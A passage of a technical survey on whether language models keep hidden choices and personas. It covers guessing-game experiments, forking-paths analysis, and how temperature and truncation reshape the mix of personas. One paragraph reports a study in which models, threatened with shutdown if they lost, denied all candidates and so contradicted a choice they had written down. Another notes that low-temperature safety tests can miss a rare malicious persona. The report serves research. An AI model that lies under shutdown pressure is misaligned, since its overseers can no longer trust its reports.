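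Baldelli and colleagues sort the failures into four types. In leakage, the model gives the secret away before anyone asks for it. In over-confirmation, it confirms both the revealed secret and another candidate. In state substitution, it denies the revealed secret but confirms a different candidate, and in all denial it rejects all five candidates. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, while GPT-OSS 120B often over-confirmed in Hangman. Qwen3 32B tended to leak the diagnosis, which probably explains why private notes hardly helped it on that task.

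A model can score low without being confused. A host that has no secret, considers the five words equally likely, and says yes to each with probability 0.2 would pass about 8% of games (0.2 × 0.8⁴), in the same range as the scores without private memory. It would deny all five words in 33% of games. Baldelli and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.3, which would cut the probability of each yes from 20% to 1% and raise the rate of all denial to 95%. Some of the denials may therefore be an artifact of the low temperature.

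They also tried Hangman on three commercial chatbots in November 2025. The reasoning summary of Google's Gemini 3 showed it picking "GALAXY" in the first turn. When the player guessed "A", it said no, because by then its word was "JUNGLE".

In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) ran a similar-looking experiment with parallel games of twenty questions, but their models had to write the selected object in every reply. Without a threat, none of the three models ever denied all the candidates. When the prompt threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied them all in 42% of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o still never did. Since the models that did this contradicted a choice they had written down, the results are evidence about deception, not about hidden choices.

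### Answers that fit no secret at all

A model that hasn't settled on a secret could still play a guessing game well if it spread its probability sensibly over the possible secrets. Most models don't do this. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they then asked whether the number was 1, 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. The ten rates of yes should add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05 because they said no to almost every number. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but its total was 2.18 when there were three numbers to choose from and 0.08 when there were twenty.

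Huang and colleagues correctly treat a total far from 1 as evidence that the model never committed to a number (or lied about it). A model that had no number in mind and considered all ten equally likely would say yes to each 10% of the time, so its total would also be 1. A total near zero therefore also means that the model's answers to the ten questions don't come from any single set of probabilities over numbers.

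Kocakir and Ugurdag found the same weakness in ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. They played five games of Bulls-and-Cows, in which the host picks a five-digit number without repeated digits and tells the player, after each guess, how many digits are in the right place and how many are right but misplaced. There are 27,216 possible numbers, so a computer can list those that still fit after each answer. At first the list shrank about as fast as it would with an honest host. But in every game, ChatGPT gave an answer between the fourth and seventh turns that left no possible number. In one game, the player guessed 73685, the only number that still fit, and ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT in four games named one that contradicted most of its answers, and in the fifth it said that it had forgotten. Five games in Turkish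 on one account are a small sample, but anyone can check the transcripts.

Some contradictions are reasoning errors that would happen even if the secret were written down. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer up to 250 questions about the size, weight and other properties of a secret object, it contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. Naming the object at every step and supplying the correct rankings reduced this only to 72.5%.

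A persona should be more stable than a secret number, because it shows in the choice of words, while the number leaves no mark on the text until someone asks about it. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) interrupted a guessing game after every turn to ask, in a side conversation, which target the model had selected. GPT-4o changed its target at least once in every game, even at temperature 0. They consider such drift a serious problem for chatbots that play personas, and come close to concluding that personas are just as unstable. But someone who reads three sentences by the stubborn neighbour can guess how the fourth will sound. The text works as the written note that the Hangman host lacked, though only for traits that have already come up.

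### Choosing first and inferring while writing

Suppose a program really did pick a persona at the start, at random, and then wrote every word in that persona's voice. Its finished texts could have exactly the same distribution as those of a model that never picks one:

$$\sum_{z} p(z) \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z) \;=\; \prod_{t} \sum_{z} p(z \mid x_{<t})\, p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

Here z is a persona, x_t is the token at position t, and x_{<t} is all the text before it. The left side describes the program drawing a persona and keeping it. The right side describes the model averaging over the personas again at each token, with weights that depend on the text so far. The two sides are equal if the model's probabilities are coherent, here meaning that the weights follow Bayes' rule as the text grows.

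If the program chooses between personas A and B from the interview before writing, the probability of two yeses is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41. If the model instead infers the persona as it writes, the first yes has probability 0.5 and raises the probability of a second to 0.82, so the probability of both is again 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. If the model didn't update on the first answer, the probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and its villagers would often switch sides between answers.

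Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated the same equivalence for their game. One host picked a number and kept it, while the other had no number and answered each guess as if the secret were drawn at random from the numbers still possible. A simulated player needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host. A benchmark that only penalises contradictions, such as the twenty questions task in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), therefore can't show whether a successful model had chosen a word.

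We can distinguish a language model from the program that chooses a persona first by regenerating answers, provided the program keeps its choice when it regenerates. If we regenerated the second answer a hundred times in each interview that begins with a yes, the program would give about 90 yeses in some interviews and 10 in others, depending on the persona it had picked. A language model would give about 82 in every interview, because the text before the second answer is always the same.

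But the undecided villager, with about 50 yeses in every interview, would also pass this test, as would any random text generator. Regeneration rules out a fixed hidden choice, but it doesn't show that the variety comes from different personas, just as the same person playing twenty questions could have thought of a teapot or a kettle. Without a fixed hidden choice, a run has no persona until its text indicates one, so it makes no sense to ask which persona "really" lay behind the first word. The split into between-persona and within-persona variation still holds, because it describes the distribution of finished texts, which is the same whether the persona is chosen at the start or emerges during writing.

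Some direct evidence suggests that models adjust to a speaker while reading. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. Each answer was then fed back to the model under a plain assistant prompt to measure how surprising each token was, based on the probability the model assigned it. Over the first 20 tokens, the answers were on average two to three times as surprising under the assistant prompt as under the original one, and the gap had narrowed considerably by token 80. This could happen because the model infers the speaker from the text, or because it only picks up the vocabulary. The three characters are also theatrical, which makes them an easy case.

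*Where is the Mind?* (2026) examined a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the Assistant from other personas. During the user's turns, activity along this direction was nearly the same whether or not the experimenters had held the model to the Assistant persona during its own turns. The persona seems to be active only while the model generates text. If so, the model has to recover it from the earlier conversation each time it replies.

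### Forking paths analysis

If the persona emerges from the text, it should be possible to find the words that decide it. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a method that could do this, though they applied it to answers and story endings. It has four steps:

1. The model writes one complete response by greedy decoding, which serves as the base path.
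2. At every token of the base path, the experimenters list the alternatives to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%. For each one, including the original token, they have the model write 30 new continuations.
3. A second model reads each continuation and extracts its outcome, such as the final answer to a question.
4. The experimenters calculate the distribution of outcomes at each position, weighted by the model's probabilities, and use a statistical model to look for abrupt changes.

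The experiment tested GPT-3.5 on 30 problems from each of seven tasks and used about a million tokens per problem. In one problem about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome for the first 33 tokens. After the model wrote "Mia" in a reasoning step, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. In some problems, the most likely answer changed at words that seem unimportant. In a maths problem, it depended on whether the model wrote "by" or opened a parenthesis.

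At least one abrupt change occurred in 63% of letter puzzles, 43% of exam questions, and 27–32% of the problems in each of two maths sets and one set of factual questions. Abrupt changes occurred in 7% of short stories that had to end in one of two given ways, and in none of the simple coin-flip puzzles. The stories most resemble the persona question, and their low figure suggests that this sort of outcome rarely depends on one word, although the prompt gave both endings in advance.

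Bigelow and colleagues suggest two explanations for forks. The model may be inferring which of several hidden processes generates the text, in which case one revealing token can change which process seems most likely. Or it may be choosing what to say next as it goes. They point out that a person who says "Billy woke up in a hole" but meant "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to fit the mistake, while a language model might. Forks alone don't show which explanation is right.

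Thirty samples are also few. If half of all continuations have some outcome, an estimate from 30 of them has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the line will jump around even where the true probability is constant. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, August 2026) measured this with two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a DeepSeek reasoning model. It used 100 exam questions and 200 samples per position, with 1,000 per position for two of the questions. With that many samples, most of the line was smooth and only the real forks remained. The error shrank roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of samples, as it should if the other jumps were chance. Resampling only every 16 tokens made the estimates near forks much worse, so skipping positions to save money is risky.

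### A persona label as the outcome

The same method would work with a persona label in place of the answer. An experimenter could have the model write the villager's interview, resample it at every token, classify each continuation as A or B, and plot the share of A. If the probabilities are coherent and the classifier is accurate, the plotted share is the posterior over personas.

A sudden drop could mean that one token was strong evidence about the speaker, as when the neighbour begins "I've drunk it since", or that the token opened a quotation and someone else started to speak, so the text around the drop needs to be read. A slow drift would mean that many weak clues were adding up. If each token favours A by only 10%, it takes about 24 tokens to move the odds from even to ten to one. A flat line near 0% or 100% would mean that the prompt had already settled the persona. A flat line at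 50% could mean that the text has not revealed the speaker yet, or that the label does not correspond to anything that lasts in the model's text.

The classifier shouldn't read the answers that come before the resampling point. If it did, and it called a villager trusting when at least two of three answers were yes, the undecided villager's line would rise from 50% to 75% after one yes and to 100% after two, without any change of persona. If the classifier reads only the next three answers, the undecided villager's line stays at 50%. With personas A and B, the line rises to 88% after one yes and 96% after two. For a villager who just tends to repeat the last answer, with the repetition probability of 0.64 used earlier, the line would go to 73% after one yes and stay there after the second, since only the last answer matters. Persona inference and this simple kind of copying would therefore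 produce different curves.

The base path should also come from ordinary sampling rather than greedy decoding. A greedy path tends to follow the most likely persona, which makes the line climb. If the martingale property described earlier holds, the line should stay flat when averaged over many sampled paths.

Nobody seems to have published a forking paths analysis with a persona label. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) came closest. It sampled love stories about a nurse from Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a few different openings, and recorded the nurse's gender and the kind of relationship. When the opening didn't specify a gender, the nurse was typically a woman in a heterosexual relationship, and specifying a female nurse changed little. Specifying a male nurse led to more same-sex relationships. Even after "nurse and his partner", the model sometimes twisted the sentence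 to make the nurse a woman. This is a coarse version of the method because it samples from a handful of positions instead of every token, and it labels a character in the story rather than the narrator.

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) tracks personas token by token without resampling. It compares a model's internal activity at every step of its reasoning with directions that stand for different personas, and records which persona scores highest and how often that changes. This takes far less compute than resampling, but a change in the highest-scoring persona may not affect the rest of the text. Resampling just before and just after such a change would show whether it does.

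## How do temperature and truncation change the mix of personas?

The tests described so far assume that the software draws each token with the probability that the model gave it. Many experiments instead use settings that change these probabilities, such as the temperature of 0.3 in the Hangman games. Temperature and truncation operate on one token at a time, but they also change how often each persona appears, because personas differ in the words they use.

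### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

At temperature T, the software replaces the model's probability for each possible next token with

$$p_T(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{1/T}}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t})^{1/T}}$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling them, and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots.

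One might expect temperature 0.5 to square the probabilities of whole texts as well, so that a text twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. That would give a different distribution, known as the power distribution:

$$P_T(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y} p(y)^{1/T}}$$

Here x and y are complete texts. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the usual token-by-token method "myopic" and contrast it with temperature scaling over the full text.

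Suppose the first word of a continuation reveals the persona. Persona A has probability 0.6 and one possible text. Persona B has probability 0.4 and four equally likely texts, each with probability 0.1. Token-level sampling at temperature 0.5 squares 0.6 and 0.4, so A's share rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Applying the same temperature to whole-text probabilities squares 0.6 and each of the four 0.1s, so A's share rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04), or 90%.

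| Temperature | Share of A, sharpening each token | Share of A, sharpening whole texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 90% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 55% | 38% |

The discrepancy comes from the denominators. After B's first word, the squares of the four quarters add up to one quarter, and dividing by that makes each of B's texts four times as likely. After A's first word, the denominator is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only if the product of these denominators is the same for every text.

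Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derive the size of the gap. With α = 1/T, the whole-text odds of A against B equal the token-level odds multiplied by

$$\exp\big[(\alpha - 1)\,(H_\alpha(\text{texts after B}) - H_\alpha(\text{texts after A}))\big]$$

H_α is the Rényi entropy, which, like ordinary entropy, measures how spread out a distribution is. In the example, it is log 4 after B and 0 after A, so the factor is 4. This is the ratio between the whole-text odds of 9 to 1 and the token-level odds of 2.25 to 1.

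Below temperature 1, whole-text sharpening therefore favours personas whose texts are predictable, sometimes to an absurd degree. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that the distributions from token-level sampling and whole-text sharpening can be arbitrarily far apart, even for texts of two tokens. For instance, if persona A has a probability of 10% and a single continuation, and persona B has 90% spread evenly over 10,000 continuations, then at temperature 0.5 A's share is about 1% with token-level sampling and about 99% with whole-text sharpening.

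Applying temperature one token at a time adds another distortion, because texts that start with the same word have their probabilities added together at that word. Shih and colleagues give the example of a model choosing between "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", each with probability 0.3. At temperature 0.5, the share of "close door" among the three drops from a third to a fifth because the other two share a first word. The same can happen to personas. If two of three equally likely neighbours start with "it" and the third starts with "to", a low temperature makes the third rarer than either of the others.

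*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls it a common misconception that lowering the temperature at each token is equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole texts. In its example, one first token leads to a single text with weight 0.40, and another leads to two texts with weight 0.25 each. At temperature 0.5, token-level sampling picks the second token 61% of the time, while whole-text sharpening picks the first token 56% of the time. Greedy decoding would pick the second token and miss the most likely text.

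Almost nobody samples whole texts exactly, because the denominator is a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly cutting a draft at a random point, rewriting the rest, and accepting or rejecting the new version according to its probability. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B solved 49.8% of 500 maths problems at temperature 1, 62.8% at temperature 0.25, and 70.6% with Karan and Du's sampler at the matching exponent of 4.

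These samplers may explore personas poorly, though. Zhou and colleagues observe that a random cut usually falls after the important decisions, so rewriting from there changes details but not the overall approach. If a 1,000-token text settles on an approach by token 20, only about 2% of cuts come early enough to change it. Their example is the choice of a proof strategy, but a persona that shows in the opening lines would rarely change for the same reason.

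### One model at three temperatures

In the interview with the villager, where personas A and B say yes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a first yes raises the probability of a second yes to 0.82. If each answer is a single token, that probability becomes 0.95 at temperature 0.5 and 0.68 at temperature 2. The table shows what an experimenter would then measure. Sequences that begin with a no have the same probabilities as the ones shown, with yes and no swapped.

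| | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second answer agrees with the first | 95% | 82% | 68% |
| Apparent ICC | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Yes, yes, yes | 47.0% | 36.5% | 25.2% |
| Yes, yes, no | 0.7% | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| Yes, no, yes | 1.1% | 4.5% | 8.0% |

The model is the same in all three columns, but only the middle one describes it. Sampling at temperature 0.5 would suggest that nearly all the variation lies between personas, while sampling at temperature 2 would suggest that most of it lies within them. The 0.82 combines uncertainty about which persona is speaking with variation within each persona. The exponent applies to this combined figure, so changing the temperature can't sharpen one without affecting the other.

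The last two rows show that the shuffling test for copying is unreliable at temperatures other than 1. At those temperatures the two sequences are not equally common, so even a model that is exactly a mixture of two personas would fail the test. It would also fail the martingale check. At temperature 0.5, after a first yes, the chance of a yes is 95.4% for the second answer but averages 96.3% for the third.

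Temperature can't create correlation between answers, so a single villager whose answers are independent has an ICC of 0 at every setting. But a low temperature magnifies any correlation that already exists, including correlation caused by copying. If one villager's answers agree 60% of the time because she sometimes repeats herself, they agree 69% of the time at temperature 0.5, and the apparent ICC rises from 0.20 to 0.38 even though there is only one persona.

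When the personas aren't equally likely, their shares change too, and rare ones are affected most. The malicious persona in the example of dangerous medical advice has probability 0.001. If its first token identifies it, it appears in about one in a million samples at temperature 0.5 and about 3% of samples at temperature 2. A safety test at a low temperature could therefore miss it. Lowering the temperature also doesn't show whether a rare bad answer came from an unlucky token or a rare persona, because the answer will probably disappear in either case.

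### When a higher temperature makes texts less varied

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that raising the temperature always raises the entropy of a single choice, such as the next token (unless the choice is already even). They then show that this fails for whole texts. Their counterexample is a toy model that writes two tokens, each of them 0 or 1:

- The first token is 1 with probability 0.51.
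- After a 1, the second token is close to a coin toss, with a probability of 0.51 for another 1.
- After a 0, the second token is 0 with probability 0.99.

The entropy of the two-token text falls from 1.553 bits at temperature 0.1 to 1.519 bits at temperature 0.5, then rises to 1.549 bits at temperature 1 and 1.72 bits at temperature 2. It falls at first because raising the temperature from a very low value makes the first token 0 more often, and the token after a 0 is far more predictable than the token after a 1. At higher temperatures, this is outweighed by the usual effect of raising the temperature, which is to make each token less predictable.

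The effect is tiny here, but it grows with the difference between the branches. Suppose the first word selects either a talkative villager, with probability 0.55, who has 1,000 equally likely things to say, or a terse one, with probability 0.45, who always says the same thing. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the terse villager's share from 45% to 40% and raises the entropy of the text from 6.5 to 6.9 bits. The text becomes more varied even though the mix of speakers becomes less varied, so the number of distinct outputs is a misleading measure of how many personas a model produces.

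Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much this matters for real language models. The mechanism depends on an early token that strongly affects how predictable the rest of the text is, such as one that determines whether the speaker is talkative or terse.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

As the temperature falls towards 0, the software picks the most probable token more and more often. If the model's probabilities are an average over many speakers, that token is the one with the most support among them, so the result resembles a vote. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small models, the ChessFormers, to predict the text of game records from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated below a ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

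At temperature 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, higher than any of the players they had learned from. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass its players.

The theory behind the experiment assumes that every player is equally likely to have written every move. At temperature 1, the model's expected result is then the average of the players' results, so it can't be better than the best player's. At a low temperature, the model can beat the best player because people blunder in different ways. Sampling then favors the good move, which gets probability from many players, over each blunder, which gets it from only a few. For the model with the ceiling of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.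 The average estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points, though the gains were much larger in a few positions.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed to improve because its data were less varied. In common positions, moves in the set with the 1500 ceiling had lower average entropy than in the other two sets, so there was less disagreement for a vote to resolve.

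Greedy decoding acts like a majority vote among personas, so it can produce a set of answers that no single persona would give. For example, three equally likely villagers might each answer two of three factual questions about the well correctly, with each villager missing a different one. If the experimenter asks each question in a separate conversation, the right answer always has a probability of two thirds, so greedy decoding gets all three right. Someone who saw only these answers might describe a well-informed persona, although the training data contained none.

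The result is different in a single conversation if the model infers who is speaking. A right answer to the first question rules out the villager who gets it wrong. The other two disagree on the second question, so either answer leaves only one, and the model's third answer will match that villager's. All three answers then match those of one real person, including the mistake. A low temperature therefore favors the most common answer among only the personas that still fit the text, and it blends personas most when the text contains little information about the speaker.

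Better performance at a low temperature doesn't prove that there were several speakers, either. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same improvement occurs with a single expert who knows the best move but sometimes moves at random. Sharpening removes those random moves, which are within-persona variation. In the case of the vote, it removes between-persona variation, but the outcome looks the same.

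*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform its sources. One is the vote, which the paper calls skill denoising. In skill selection, the model relies on whichever source knows the subject. In skill generalization, it combines facts from several sources to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

One experiment tested denoising with paragraphs about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts who each held false beliefs about many of the facts. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a GPT-2 model trained on the paragraphs got over 80% right under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. About 20 of the 100 experts agree on the correct answer to any question, while the other 80 are scattered over many wrong ones, so the correct answer is the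 most common.

Skill selection works through the posterior over personas, since a question about law makes it more probable that a lawyer wrote the answer. It therefore doesn't depend on a low temperature, though it does require training data in which people write mostly about what they know.

### When temperature changes almost nothing

Some outputs barely respond to temperature. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate people's ability from 1 to 5 based on 60 sentences about them doing things such as baking a cake. Half the sentences contained the word "even" and half contained "only". They ran each sentence 20 times at temperature 1 with each of four layouts of the scale, and the model gave every "only" sentence a 5 every time. The 108 human participants averaged 4.31 on those sentences and disagreed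 with each other. Brousse and Radpour then repeated a subset of the items at temperatures from 0 to 2, again with 20 samples per setting, and the model's ratings stayed highly stable.

Temperature can only spread out probability that the model has already given to other answers. For example, if a rating of 5 has a probability of 99.99% at temperature 1 and one other rating has the rest, temperature 2 lowers the probability of a 5 only to about 99%, and 20 samples will usually all be 5s.

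Brousse and Radpour conclude that repeated runs of a model show noise around one fixed judgment, whereas differences between people reflect real differences in how they interpret the sentence. Their claim about the model goes further than the data. Ratings that never change contain no variation to explain, and they could come from a single persona with a firm opinion or from a hundred personas who all agree about the word "only".

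Raising the temperature also affects a one-token rating less than it affects longer text. If the model were as sure of each token in a 500-token text as it is of the rating, about one in twenty such texts would contain an unlikely token at temperature 1. At temperature 2, each text would contain five unlikely tokens on average, and any of them could change the rest of the text.

### What truncation removes

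The formula for truncation uses an allowed set of tokens at each step:

$$p_{\text{trunc}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \begin{cases} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) / Z & \text{if } x_t \text{ is in the allowed set} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Top-k fixes how many tokens are allowed, and top-p fixes the total probability they must reach. A third common method, min-p, keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the most probable token's.

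Suppose four personas each begin with a different word, and the words have probabilities 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three words, because the first two probabilities add up to only 0.85 and the first three to 0.95. This removes the fourth persona. Min-p at 0.2 sets a threshold of 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11, which removes the third and fourth personas.

A low temperature makes a rare persona rarer, but truncation can remove it completely. Without truncation, 1,000 samples would almost certainly include the fourth persona. With top-p at 0.9, even a million samples won't include it unless it can also open with one of the allowed words. Even then, every later token that would reveal the persona must also fall within the top-p cutoff.

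The order of temperature and truncation also matters, because temperature changes the probabilities that top-p and min-p use. The table gives the shares of the four personas, rounded to whole percentages.

| Settings | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 58% | 32% | 11% | 0% |
| Min-p 0.2 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
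| Temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.9 | 77% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 2, then top-p 0.9 | 41% | 30% | 17% | 12% |
| Top-p 0.9, then temperature 2 | 46% | 34% | 20% | 0% |

Two studies that both report "temperature 2, top-p 0.9" can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the fourth persona exists. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Min-k Sampling* that a high temperature adds both variety among plausible tokens and nonsense from the tail, and that the usual methods don't separate these effects. In their tests, top-k, top-p and min-p produced over 90% noise once the temperature exceeded 2. Their method cuts off the tokens below the steepest drop in the model's raw scores and applies the temperature afterwards, so the allowed set is the same at every temperature. That would make a temperature experiment easier to interpret, although a persona below the drop would still be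 missing.

*Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) measured how often the choice of truncation method changes the text. Most methods sort the tokens by probability and cut the list, so for any two such methods, one's allowed set always contains the other's. Run side by side, the two can therefore write identical text until a draw lands on a token that only one of them allows. Khanbayov and Kurban did this with Qwen3-1.7B on 200 school maths problems, comparing min-p at 0.05 with top-p at 0.95. The texts had diverged in 73% of cases after 256 tokens and in 93.5% after 1,024.

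Accuracy hardly differed between the methods compared, so most of these forks didn't matter for the answer to a maths problem. We don't know whether they affect the persona, but the same side-by-side design could measure this with a persona label in place of the correct answer. Each pair that never diverges contributes a difference of exactly zero, which makes the comparison more precise than one between independent runs.

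### Errors in the tail

Truncation is useful because improbable tokens include mistakes as well as words from rare speakers. If each token has a 0.2% chance of being a mistake, 63% of 500-token texts will contain at least one. An experimenter who samples without truncation will attribute some of these mistakes to unusual personas.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, give a reason to expect such slips. Training penalizes a model without limit if it gives zero probability to a word that then occurs, so the model learns to put a little probability on everything. They describe its output as a mixture,

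$$p = \lambda\, p^{*} + (1 - \lambda)\, q$$

where p* is the true distribution of language, q is a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. The goal of truncation is then to undo the smoothing and recover the words that p* allows. This has the same form as the persona mixture, except that one component is noise and corresponds to no speaker.

They show the danger with a much simpler model, which predicts each word from the previous four. When they mixed a uniform distribution into it, the text turned into nonsense as soon as a sampled word created a sequence that wasn't in the training data, because every later prediction then depended on an unfamiliar sequence. Large language models cope better with strange input, but a slip still stays in the context. If the neighbour's second word is "accordion", the model has to continue as someone who would write that. A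 slip can therefore change the persona for the rest of the run, and the samples will then differ because their speakers differ, even though sampling noise caused the change.

Hewitt and colleagues defend some kinds of truncation, but they show that top-p can remove good words. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 removes "was" and "'s", which are also good English. After "Donald", the same setting leaves only "Trump". They recommend removing a word only if its probability is both very low in absolute terms and low for the context, with a basic threshold of around 0.0009. This rule would keep all the personas in the four-persona example. Under top-p, a persona at 5% and a typing error at 0.001% are both in the tail, but a low threshold can separate them because their probabilities are far apart. That doesn't help when a persona and an error are both at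 0.01%.

Researchers also disagree about whether min-p is better than the older methods. Nguyen and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and reported higher quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the evidence and found that the original paper had left out a third of the human ratings. With the full data, min-p was significantly better in only one of twelve comparisons after correction for multiple tests. On a maths benchmark, it had no consistent advantage once every method got the same amount of tuning. Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study, in which they applied temperature before truncation instead of after it, but Schaeffer and colleagues found no overall advantage there either.

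The criticism looks sound, though small differences are hard to rule out. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that detecting a difference of one percentage point takes between 8 and 32 samples per question on three common benchmarks, and about 210 on a fourth. The dispute is about quality, diversity and accuracy, and a method could match other methods on all three but still remove a persona with a 10% share.

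### Settings for a fair measurement

To measure the model's own mix of personas, an experimenter should sample at temperature 1 with truncation switched off (top-p at 1, min-p at 0 and no top-k limit). This lets in some slips, but they are easier to handle afterwards than during sampling. Short answers help most, because at a slip rate of 0.2% per token, only 4% of 20-token answers contain a slip. The experimenter can also discard garbled texts before assigning personas. This leaves each persona's share unchanged if slips are equally common in all personas, whereas truncation removes the rare personas first.

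A second run with a very low threshold, such as 0.0003, shows how much the tail affects the ICC. If the ICC stays the same, slips probably weren't inflating it. If it falls, the experimenter needs to check whether the texts that disappeared sounded like unusual people or contained broken sentences.

If the samples already exist, or a service doesn't allow temperature 1, it may be possible to correct the results by weighting each sample by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the settings that produced it. Azizi and colleagues use weights of this kind for the opposite purpose, to turn token-level samples into samples from a sharpened distribution. The correction requires access to the model's probabilities. It also works poorly for long texts, where a few samples end up with nearly all the weight, and it can't recover anything truncation removed.

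Comparing two estimates of the between-persona share can also reveal the problem in finished data. One estimate comes from pairs of answers under the open prompt, and the other from subtracting the variance under a fixed persona from the total variance. For personas A and B, both methods give 0.64 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, pairs give 0.91 and subtraction gives 0.95, because a fixed persona A now says yes 99% of the time. At temperature 2, pairs give 0.36 and subtraction gives 0.25. Copying or an inaccurate description of the persona could also make the two estimates differ, but the sampling settings are the easiest explanation to check.

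## Can samples be grouped by persona, and are the groups real?

The examples so far specified that villager A says yes 90% of the time and villager B says yes 10% of the time. An experimenter who samples from an open prompt has no such list of personas, so the natural approach is to sort the samples into groups and check whether each group reads like one kind of speaker. Showing that the groups are personas is much harder than finding them, because clustering software will divide almost any data into groups.

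### The procedure

1. Draw several hundred samples from one prompt, at temperature 1 and without truncation, so that the settings don't change the mix.
2. Turn each sample into a list of numbers that describes it.
3. Run a clustering method, which puts samples with similar numbers in the same group.
4. Choose the number of groups.
5. Test the groups on text that played no part in forming them.

The description in step 2 matters most, because the software can't find a difference that isn't in the numbers. The easiest description to produce is an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a separate network calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. But embeddings tend to reflect the subject more than the voice. With the well prompt, they would probably separate continuations about the lab from continuations about the county's letters, regardless of who was speaking.

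A second model can also read each sample and label the speaker's traits, but the topic can influence these labels too. *HumT DumT* (2025) looked for the implicit speakers of model outputs by putting "___ said" before each output, having BERT, an older language model, fill in the blank, and then clustering the most common words. Many of the words were occupations that matched the topic of the prompt rather than the tone of the answer.

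The experimenter can also ask the same twenty questions in every continuation and record the answers as ones and zeros. This description is the easiest to test, because the earlier checks for copying apply directly. A fourth approach is to train the embedding to recognize authors. Dahiya (2026) did this with human text in *Mind the Gaps*, then grouped the text around a few "seed people" and trained a separate add-on to a language model for each group. Such an embedding should suit model samples better than one trained on meaning, though Dahiya used it to imitate a real population, not to find personas in a model's output.

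*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) uses a simple clustering method. It takes the first response as a seed, groups it with every response that is similar enough to it, and then repeats this with the first response left over. K-means is more elaborate. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each sample to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

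### Why grouping by meaning doesn't group by persona

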